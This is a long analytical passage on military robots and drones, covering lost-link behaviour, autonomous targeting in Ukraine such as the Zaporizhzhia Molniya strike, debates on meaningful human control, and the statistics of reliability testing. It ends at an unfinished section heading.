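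An arming lock keeps a weapon or a dangerous function switched off until certain conditions are met, such as a minimum distance from the crew. The runaway boat in California had a lock of this kind, and a single mistaken message removed it. A lock that requires both a radio message and a switch operated by hand is much harder to open by accident, but somebody has to be next to the robot to operate the switch, so this kind of lock is most useful before launch.

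Self-destruction can keep a robot out of enemy hands and prevent any later attack, but the explosion or debris may hit people below. If the charge fails, whoever finds the robot has to deal with an unexploded bomb.

A more flexible method is to pair a complex controller with a simple monitor. The complex controller flies the drone most of the time. The monitor constantly predicts whether the drone is about to break one of a few rules, such as a minimum altitude. If so, it hands control to a simple backup program, which might only be able to climb or turn away. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A system on American F-16 fighters applies the same principle to human pilots, pulling the aircraft up if it predicts a crash into the ground.

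The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second needs 60 metres to turn before a boundary. If the monitor checks its position twice a second, the drone can travel 12.5 metres between checks. If the position may also be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor must take over at least

60 + 12.5 + 20 = 92.5 metres

before the boundary. Engineers can test a program with so few rules much more thoroughly than the software it supervises.

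But a monitor can enforce a rule only if its sensors can measure what the rule depends on. Altitude is fairly easy to measure. To enforce a rule against attacking civilian vehicles, the monitor would have to identify vehicles, and it could make the same mistakes as the main software. Even a simple rule can be wrong in an unforeseen situation. A rule to stay 80 metres from everything is sensible for a boat on the open sea, but it helped to capsize another vessel when the boat following it was on a tow rope.

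### What a robot does when the link is lost

Radio links fail often enough that every remotely controlled robot needs a plan for losing contact. A former bomb-disposal operator, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that lost communication was his team's most common cause of mission failure, especially when buildings or ditches blocked the signal. According to Breaking Defense (2011), the Pentagon's chief weapons tester found that year that the Fire Scout did not complete more than half of its missions in training and at sea, largely because of link problems, though the Navy rejected much of his review.

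One failure can also disconnect a whole fleet. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, left about two dozen US Navy drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) cites internal Navy documents about this and earlier disruptions, including one in April 2025, when Starlink had trouble carrying enough data for several boats and flying drones at once. A larger swarm may therefore be more likely to lose its link, even without enemy interference.

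A robot's software needs a time limit after which silence counts as a lost link. If the limit is one second, brief interruptions will ruin many missions. If it is 30 seconds, a drone at 25 metres per second will fly 750 metres without anybody in control. Once the limit passes, the robot can return, stay where it is, land, destroy itself or carry on. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes circling until the link returns as normal for uncrewed aircraft. The table compares these choices for three missions.

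| Lost-link behaviour | Surveillance drone | Attack drone | Ground robot carrying a wounded soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to start | Often the best choice, but the drone needs to know its position and may lead the enemy to its crew | Brings a live warhead back towards its own side | Takes the soldier back to the place that others wanted to get him out of |
| Circle or stop | The link may return before the fuel runs out; enemy defences have longer to shoot | Keeps a warhead over an area where people may be moving about | Leaves the soldier in the open |
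| Land or shut down | The enemy may capture its cameras, radio and data | Leaves explosives for civilians or the enemy to find | Strands the soldier until somebody comes |
| Self-destruct | Protects secrets, but debris may hit people | Ends the attack, but the blast may kill people below | Kills the soldier |
| Carry on | May collect useful pictures or cross a border | May hit the right target, or one that has changed since launch | May reach the medics, or drive into an obstacle that an operator would have avoided |

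No row is safe in all three columns, and the best choice for a single robot can change during a mission. An evacuation robot should probably turn back if it loses its link on the way to a casualty, but carry on if the casualty is on board and most of the journey is over. For an attack drone, carrying on is more acceptable if a person has already picked the target and only seconds remain, which is the idea behind last-mile autonomy. Crews could change the setting at each stage, but a crew under fire may forget, and they cannot change it after the link has failed.

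A lost-link plan may also fail to start. On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout about 75 minutes into a test flight. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew about 37 kilometres the wrong way, entering the restricted airspace around Washington. A command had apparently reached it just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, causing the software to abandon the routine.

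IEEE Spectrum reported that the Fire Scout helicopter was out of control for about half an hour and that the Navy nearly sent fighters to intercept it. Operators regained control by switching to a second ground station. The helicopter had transmitted a code for lost communications, so air traffic controllers knew that nobody was flying it. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but a fault that appears only when a command arrives at exactly the wrong moment can easily go unnoticed for that long.

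Losing the link can also be the first sign of a bigger problem. On 9 April 2026 a US Navy Triton, a surveillance drone that costs about $240 million, sent the code for lost communications near the Strait of Hormuz. About 70 minutes later it sent the emergency code and disappeared from flight-tracking data at about 2,800 metres. A week later, the Navy still did not know whether an attack or a malfunction had caused the crash, according to Ynet's *High-end $240 million US drone crashes off Hormuz; circumstances under review* (2026). The Triton appears to have flown for more than an hour after losing its link, so the lost link alone probably did not bring it down.

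### Stray drones over the Baltic states

Several Ukrainian attack drones have flown into NATO countries in 2026 during strikes on Russian oil ports. Within about 48 hours in March, one crashed in Lithuania, another exploded in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of a power station in Estonia. Nobody was hurt. *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (Military Times, 2026) describes Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation as a likely cause. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and over such distances a small navigation error can take a drone far off course.

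Officials disagree about whether Russia is sending the drones there on purpose. In March, Western officials described the incidents as accidents. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) reported that by May, Lithuania's foreign minister was accusing Russia of redirecting the drones "deliberately", and Ukraine's foreign ministry agreed. Wreckage cannot easily settle the question, because a drone that Russia steered into Estonia may look just like one thrown off course by Russia's efforts to protect a nearby port.

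A geofence based on satellite navigation would not reliably have kept these drones out, because the false signals would have misled it too. A short timer would not have worked either, because the drones needed hours to reach their targets. Since they can fly far enough to hit distant ports, they can also endanger distant countries when they go astray.

Stopping the drones is then up to the countries they fly over. Latvian radar detected the March drone about ten minutes before it exploded, but nobody shot it down. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter jet based in Lithuania shot down a drone over southern Estonia. On the night before 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and authorities briefly told people in all three Baltic countries to take shelter, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova,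 2026). Fighter jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed both times, according to *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (Euronews, 2026).

A runaway drone can do political damage without killing anyone. In May, one crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rezekne. The crash exposed tensions over security within the governing coalition, and Prime Minister Evika Silina announced her resignation a week later, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

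### When a wounded soldier depends on the robot

Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. They completed more than 9,000 missions in March 2026, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026), and 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October. Evacuations are a small part of this work, and ground robots still account for at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

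A supply robot that stops may leave soldiers short of food or ammunition, and one carrying a casualty may leave him unable to get off, possibly with enemy drones overhead. Small Wars Journal (2025) names connectivity as one of the biggest challenges for this reason, and front-line units use several communication channels in parallel. *Ukrainian robot survives artillery, mines and FPVs to save wounded soldier* (Euromaidan Press) reports that in October 2025 a robot called Zmiy lost contact with its crew for an hour and a half under heavy fire while evacuating a man near Pokrovsk. The link came back, and medics saved him.

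A robot can get stuck even when its radio link works. In UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*, a robot called Gimli got stuck in mud in an open field with the soldier on board. The crew sent a smaller robot, Ardal, to pull it free, and the evacuation took more than six hours. Crews sometimes need more than one spare. The mission in Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* took four robots, partly because Russian forces now target evacuations. When crews expect communication problems, they can move the robot into cover first, which is safer than letting it stop wherever the signal fails.

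When a robot fails, other soldiers may have to take the risk it was meant to spare them. After a Russian drone hit an evacuation robot carrying a wounded man about four kilometres into its return journey, soldiers from a neighbouring unit had to get him out, according to Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline*. Troops also go into dangerous areas to recover empty robots. UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV* reports that a soldier drove a recovery vehicle into the danger zone and used ramps to load the damaged robot.

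Figures on losses are scarce. A company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told Euromaidan Press that his unit had lost two ground robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to a drone. At that rate of one loss in 30 missions, Ukraine would have lost about 1,050 robots in October 2026. But 60 missions by one unit are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 10%. The figures also don't include how many of the missions involved passengers, or what happened to those passengers.

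Even with a loss rate of one in 30, evacuation by robot may be better than waiting or sending a crewed vehicle. Wounded soldiers wait a week on average for evacuation, according to an account published by CEPA, an American policy institute, and some have died waiting. In one case, a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle on its way to a casualty, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the casualty. Robots can also keep going after damage that would probably have killed a driver. In November 2025, a robot called MAUL lost a wheel to a mine and took a direct hit from a drone but still brought back a soldier who had spent 33 days behind Russian positions, according to UNN's *The Ukrainian MAUL evacuation robot managed to evacuate a wounded soldier* (2026).

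Ukrainian engineers are trying to make ground robots less dependent on the link. UA.News describes an AI-assisted mission in which a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres along a set route without an operator's help. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser sensor, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles. This should let it keep moving when Starlink fails. Autonomous driving would not have helped much in the Kharkiv field, where Gimli needed a tow.

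## How much control do personnel keep in today's wars?

In most drone attacks in Ukraine, a person still seems to choose the target. But that person often loses sight of it in the last seconds and can no longer call off the attack. Both armies have also tried drones that fly into an area without a radio link and choose what to hit there.

Four questions help describe these differences better than phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop": who chose the specific target, who could see it, who could abort the attack, and how late they could do so.

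| Weapon | Who chose the specific target? | Who could see it? | Who could abort? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone with a radio link | The pilot | The pilot, by video | The pilot | Impact, or the release of a bomb |
| Piloted drone with a fibre-optic cable | The pilot | The pilot, by video | The pilot | Impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Drone with last-mile autonomy | The operator | The operator, until the link fails | The operator, until the link fails | Often only until the last seconds |
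| Shahed-136 sent to fixed coordinates | The people who planned the strike | Nobody | Nobody | Launch |
| Russian Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Apparently software, at a petrol station that operators had chosen | Nobody | Nobody | Launch |
| Ukrainian "Terminator" quadcopters, 2024 | Software, in an area that people had chosen | Nobody | Nobody | Launch |

The first row assumes that the radio link holds, and the last relies on one drone maker's account.

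A drone pilot's control protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. Human Rights Watch investigated how Russian forces used small quadcopters to attack civilians in Kherson. Drone attacks there killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between 1 May and 16 December 2024.

The Shahed and the Molniya differ only in who or what selects the exact object to strike. Nobody watches either weapon in flight or can recall it. A missing radio link therefore does not make a weapon autonomous, but if the weapon does select its own target, nobody can correct the selection.

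### Last-mile autonomy in practice

With last-mile autonomy, an operator finds and marks a target on the video, and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. The Russian and Ukrainian armies now both do this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. This is evidence of fast growth, but without a starting number it doesn't show how common such strikes are.

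In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. If the link failed just after the lock, nobody could stop the drone for the rest of its flight, about 20 seconds at the speed in the earlier example, even if an ambulance pulled up beside the vehicle.

Target lock is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for $150 and up that adds a camera and target lock to another maker's drone. The company says the module multiplies hit rates by two to five and adds 10% to 20% to the drone's cost. Even if the hit rate only doubles and the cost rises by 20%, each hit costs 40% less (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6). These are the seller's figures, but they help explain why armies want the technology.

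The ministry also said that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That would be true even if the person only launched a drone and left it to search for its own target. An assurance that a person approves every target would be much stronger.

### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One drone struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

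Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that software had chosen the drone's final target. Its reporters had spoken to Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the investigators who examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), these experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that it could stay on course using stored images of the terrain. They think that near the station, its software looked for objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picked one to attack.

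The experts had several kinds of evidence for this, but each leaves something open.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and air defences picked up no radio signals from them | Nobody steered the drones or could stop them | They could have been flying to fixed points |
| They carried cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | They could analyse pictures on board | The computer could have been for navigation only |
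| The computer's memory contained terrain images | The drones could navigate without satellites | How the drones chose targets |
| The computer's code listed types of object to attack | Somebody had prepared the software to select targets | Which object it selected on 6 July |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the investigation, explicitly makes the point about antennas. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer.

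The reporters could check only part of this account. They saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed were its products. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so the description of its computer and code depends on Ukrainian officials, who, as a party to the war, have an interest in how the attack looks. Still, Ukrainian experts had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and Russia had reportedly been testing such drones over the city since May. The drone probably selected its own target, and a propane tank is a reasonable guess based on the list in the code.

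The autonomous part of the attack was the choice of an object at the petrol station, but a flight failure caused the deaths. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach, while The Insider reports that it failed to manoeuvre around it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software mistook the three people for a target, and it may have correctly recognised a propane tank.

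But autonomy removed a chance to prevent the deaths. A pilot with a video link might have seen the wall and steered away from it, or seen the people and aborted the attack. At 25 metres per second, the drone would have taken more than nine minutes to fly 14 kilometres, and nobody could control it during that time. A person had still decided to attack a petrol station, where a direct hit on a propane tank could also have killed people.

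Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed. Some news outlets made a broader claim. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* describes them as apparently the first deaths of non-combatants from autonomous weapons. That cannot be right if mines count as autonomous weapons, as the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks they do.

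Russia's V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since February 2025, reportedly also selects targets by image recognition. Ukrainian officials have found the same Nvidia computer in an upgraded Shahed and in a cruise missile, though the computer alone does not prove that those weapons choose targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said the day after the Zaporizhzhia attack that fully automated Shaheds were "only a matter of time", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026).

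### How Zaporizhzhia tries to confuse the drones

Some drones fly without an operator link that could be jammed, so Ukrainian forces have to shoot them down or block their path. They have shot down at least one AI-equipped Molniya, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes this as the first confirmed interception of that version. The city's defences also include about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting.

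Other measures target the software. The Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* describes how people in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to hide their shape from the drones' cameras. This could work for the same reason that camouflage netting lowered the vehicle detector's scores in the Dutch experiment, but none of these reports includes a test of the sheeting. Russian developers could also add pictures of covered tanks to their training data.

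Hiding a tank may not save the people near it. A drone that cannot find its intended target still carries a live warhead, and nobody can redirect it. It may attack another object on its target list or crash.

### Ukraine's own autonomous drones

Ukraine has tested such weapons too. In a New Scientist interview published in June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 trial near the front-line towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then entered "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets themselves, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. The drones sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The people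 who later sent piloted drones to inspect the area concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Later reports disagree about the details:

- Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives two dead soldiers, and dev.ua gives "several".
- *Line Crossed?* also describes the killings as confirmed, but it was the drone maker who confirmed them. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted that the Ukrainian government had not.
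- The Los Angeles Times calls its source an official, although Kokhanovskyy works in the defence industry.
- AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* attributes the drones to Kokhanovskyy's company, while dev.ua reports that the Ukrainian military carried out the test. Both could be true.

All these reports rely on the same interview, so they do not corroborate one another. "A couple" is the closest to Kokhanovskyy's own words. Nobody watched the drones attack, and the deaths were inferred from pictures taken afterwards on a battlefield where soldiers were dying from many other causes. The test probably took place, but how many people it killed, if any, is uncertain.

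Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until this summer, may be a further source. The Tom's Hardware article on Zaporizhzhia appears to credit him with saying that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. If he did, a senior politician has supported the story, though he may have been repeating what others told him.

Kokhanovskyy says government restrictions kept the project from going further. An academic who spoke to New Scientist instead concluded that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with a human in the loop. Neither explanation comes with data, and Kokhanovskyy, as a drone maker, has a commercial reason to blame restrictions.

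Sources describe the restriction differently. Small Wars Journal describes a general ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, which would rule out the AI-guided strikes that the defence ministry advertises. Dev.ua describes a narrower ban covering attacks on enemy personnel, which fits the ministry's statements better. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rules.

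Fedorov also told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, against fuel storage and military equipment. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The government could argue that testing a weapon is not fielding it, but the distinction makes little difference to people near a target.

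### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

Many accounts of autonomous weapons date the first killing by an autonomous drone earlier, to the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, and cite the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). Some add that the drone killed people or malfunctioned.

The panel's text contains neither claim. It says that uncrewed aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It gives no date, place or victim for any particular Kargu-2 strike. It adds that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This describes what the weapons could do without a link to an operator, but they may still have had one.

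The claim about deaths may come from the next paragraph, which mentions "significant casualties". The phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the panel says were losing to a combination of uncrewed aircraft and autonomous weapons. Some Pantsir crew members may well have died, but the panel does not attribute any death to Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an early legal analysis, likewise notes that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

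The panel's passage therefore answers none of the four questions for any attack. Zaporizhzhia is much better documented, mainly because investigators recovered computers they could read.

### Why people are losing control

Jamming is probably the main reason for giving drones more autonomy in Ukraine. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. A drone that needs no radio link avoids this problem and does not give away its operator's position. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) adds that AI could reduce the need for drone operators and make up for human limits in identifying targets.

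People can still choose a drone's targets despite jamming. Fibre-optic cables keep the pilot in control, and last-mile autonomy lets a person choose the target before the link fails. Russia also uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. It has relied on them more since SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Armies have most reason to let drones choose targets where these methods do not work, such as when the target is beyond the reach of a cable or relay.

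Faster targeting also leaves people less time to review each strike. The US military claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, partly with the help of AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Each target may have been reviewed for much longer, since many teams can work at once, but one commander could not have examined them all.

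Large numbers of drones have a similar effect. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed more than 200 drones that it said one soldier was controlling. If that soldier divided an hour equally among 200 drones, each would get 18 seconds. The US Air Force plans to buy more than 150 uncrewed jets by the end of the decade to fly with crewed fighters. In October, an F-22 pilot gave one of these jets general tactical instructions, and its software worked out how to follow them.

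Many officers and politicians see having robots do the fighting as a way to save their own soldiers. For that reason, Fedorov said in July that robots and drones should fight whenever possible, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. An army short of soldiers will also have too few people to watch the robots.

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, is one sign that the number of military robots will keep growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. The project's leaders want to nominate a commander by 7 January. Congress has to pass a law to create a command of this kind,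 but the leaders write that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if it does not.

The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and on a large scale. The quoted mission does not specify who should approve targets, which other Pentagon rules cover. The memo also requires guidance on robotics careers in the armed services. If those careers produce many trained operators, the number of drones could grow without each person having to supervise more of them.

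### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Losing human control would matter less if machines made better decisions. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not feel fear or anger, and it does not have to shoot first to save its own life.

The legal scholar Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. In one of his examples, a soldier meets a frightened mother whose children have realistic toy guns. A rested soldier might understand the scene, but a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has just lost a close friend could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger or pull the trigger by reflex.

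Heller admits that understanding people's intentions sometimes matters and that machines will never do it as humans do. But he argues that much of the law depends on simpler tasks, such as recognising combatants or a surrender, which he regards as mostly object recognition. He also notes that people already use weapons they cannot correct. Civilians may arrive at the target during a cruise missile's flight, which can last up to 15 minutes. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers.

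Heller's account of human weakness is convincing, and the Patriot and Vincennes crews fit it well. His confidence in machines is a forecast, and detectors that lose much of their accuracy when a net covers a tank are not yet good evidence for it. Recognising surrender may also be harder than he suggests, because an enemy can fake it and a frightened person may signal it badly.

Critics reply that even if machines make fewer mistakes, their mistakes repeat and are harder to correct. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a day. Human pilots hit the wrong target in 2% of them, for various reasons. Autonomous drones always hit the wrong target in fresh snow, which falls on one day in 100, and make no mistakes otherwise. Over 100 days, the pilots make about 200 wrong attacks, while the drones make 100, all on the same day.

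The drones do better on average, but all their mistakes happen on the same day. If somebody can see the first few strikes and ground the remaining drones, the number of wrong strikes might fall from 100 to five or ten. If all 100 drones take off together without a communications link, nobody can stop any of them. An army therefore gains most from accurate machines when people can still see what the machines hit. A pilot who sees a child on the screen can prevent even the first wrong strike.

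Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, similarly objects that a human pilot may hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, even from far away, while software reacts to the pattern it has learned regardless of who is standing nearby. Heller answers that anger and stress in combat do more harm than compassion prevents. What happened in Kherson gives Heller's answer some support, since people were flying the drones there.

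The war in Ukraine has not settled whether people or machines make more mistakes, and drones that fly without a link to an operator make the question harder to study. Small Wars Journal points out that these drones may leave no video or operator's log. An army could launch hundreds and learn what they hit only from what it later finds on the ground, which makes errors and crimes easy to miss or deny.

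Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", in which people establish before using a weapon that it can follow the law. Ayeza Areej, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that a certificate covers only certain conditions at a certain time. She worries most about weapons that keep learning after deployment, because an enemy could feed them misleading data. She acknowledges that the drones in the 2024 test and at Zaporizhzhia are not known to learn this way. But even a weapon that never changes may face conditions that its certifiers did not test.

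### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a different replacement for meaningful human control, which they define as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They think this does not suit war, because an enemy can cut the communications link and waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed. They would rather treat the machine somewhat like a junior officer under "mission command". In this approach, used by many Western armies, a commander explains the purpose of a mission, sets limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

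The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who wanted people to give machines instructions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients leave instructions for their doctors. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on military doctrine instead. They accept that mutual trust, one of the doctrine's main principles, does not apply to machines, because a commander can have confidence in a robot that has performed well but the robot cannot trust the commander.

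"Command" describes fairly well what people keep when a link fails, because they have chosen the purpose and the limits and the machine does the rest. That description could also apply to the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose operators gave it a destination and a list of things to attack. Without further requirements, an army could call almost any launch "command". Hepworth and colleagues would ask for much more, including extensive training for people and machines together and constraints that reflect law and ethics.

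A fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues shows how difficult such limits are to apply. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital on a ground robot and tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the path, and the detour would add 7%. The robot's message does not get through, so the robot takes the detour without hearing from him. The commander approves when the message reaches him later, and Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success.

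For an ambulance, that is probably the right choice, because waiting could kill the patient and the commander can still order the robot to turn back once the link returns. An armed drone that lost its link might find its approved target gone and attack something else that seemed to serve the commander's purpose, before the commander could approve or reject the new target.

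## Can a military know before deployment how often a robot will fail?

A military can identify an unreliable robot with a few tests, but it needs far more to prove that a robot is reliable. If a robot fails on half its missions, ten test missions have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails once in 10,000 missions, 3,000 test missions will probably produce no failures, yet an army that uses it 10,000 times a month will average about one failure a month.

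### What a clean test proves

Suppose a drone completes n test flights without a failure. If every flight has the same chance p of failing and no flight affects another, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a run this good less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean flights, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 flights.

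The 95% is the chance that the test catches a drone that fails once in 1,000 flights, so such a drone would still pass about one time in 20. The real failure rate may also be far below the limit, but the testers would need more flights to show that.

| Clean test flights | Failure rate is probably below | Failures per 10,000 sorties at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
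| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

If its robots fail on 1 in 1,000 sorties, an army that flies 10,000 sorties a month should expect about 10 failures a month, or 120 a year. Most might be harmless crashes, but if one failure in 20 led to an unintended engagement, the army would have six such engagements a year.

If the drone fails once during the test, testers need about 4,700 flights instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and if it fails twice they need about 6,300. If engineers repair the fault, they have changed the drone, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Soldiers will probably make the same mistakes in the field as operators make in the test, so testers should count flights that failed because of those mistakes, even though they may be tempted to leave them out.

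The cost of testing depends on the weapon. Using up 3,000 one-way drones at $1,000 each would cost $3 million. Firing 3,000 interceptor missiles at $4 million each would cost $12 billion, so nobody will do it. For the Patriot, even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have been far too high. Proving a rate below one in a million, the rough estimate given earlier for 2003, would have taken three million encounters without a failure. Testing one friendly aircraft a minute, day and night, would take almost six years.

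The flights also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly 100 sorties a day for 30 days, and the software fails on every flight in one kind of weather but never otherwise. The 3,000 flights cover only 30 days of weather, so if none fails, the testers learn only that that kind of weather occurs on fewer than about one day in 10.

### Why the rate changes in combat

A measured failure rate applies only to missions like those in the test. Suppose a drone always attacks the wrong vehicle when thick smoke drifts across its view, and makes no other mistakes. On the test range, such smoke appears on one flight in 10,000, so there is a 74% chance that 3,000 test flights would reveal no failures. If an enemy then notices the weakness and makes smoke on one flight in 10, the same drone's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

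Tests can also be too easy. Three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Congress's audit office published a report on how the Navy had tested Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. According to *Machine Failing*, some tests were on land in New Jersey, where the system could not fire missiles. At sea, the mock threats came from a predictable area, and crews knew a test was about to begin when other aircraft left. A crew that knows roughly when and where an attack will come does not have to decide whether an unexpected aircraft is an airliner.

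Testers sometimes overlook ordinary conditions. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Scharre points out that everybody knew about the date line, but testers had not discovered how the software would react to it.

Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. Just 30 conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a billion combinations, and testing one per second would take 34 years. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so at that rate its software would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may never matter, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that program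 had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers checked it more thoroughly than would be workable for much larger programs.

Software updates are a further problem because test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. Before the Gulf War, a partial improvement to the Patriot's clock calculation turned a nearly harmless rounding error into a deadly one. If an army updates a drone every two weeks and wants 3,000 failure-free flights for each version, it has to make about 214 test flights a day. In practice, engineers repeat the tests most likely to reveal faults caused by the update and assume that the other results still hold.

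Simulators can run millions of missions cheaply, but only with the smoke, radar echoes and enemy tricks that somebody has programmed into them. Testers can also give the robot deliberately difficult cases. This is a good way to discover how it fails, but it doesn't measure how often it fails in combat, because the testers choose how frequently the difficult cases occur.

### How the US military grades the risk

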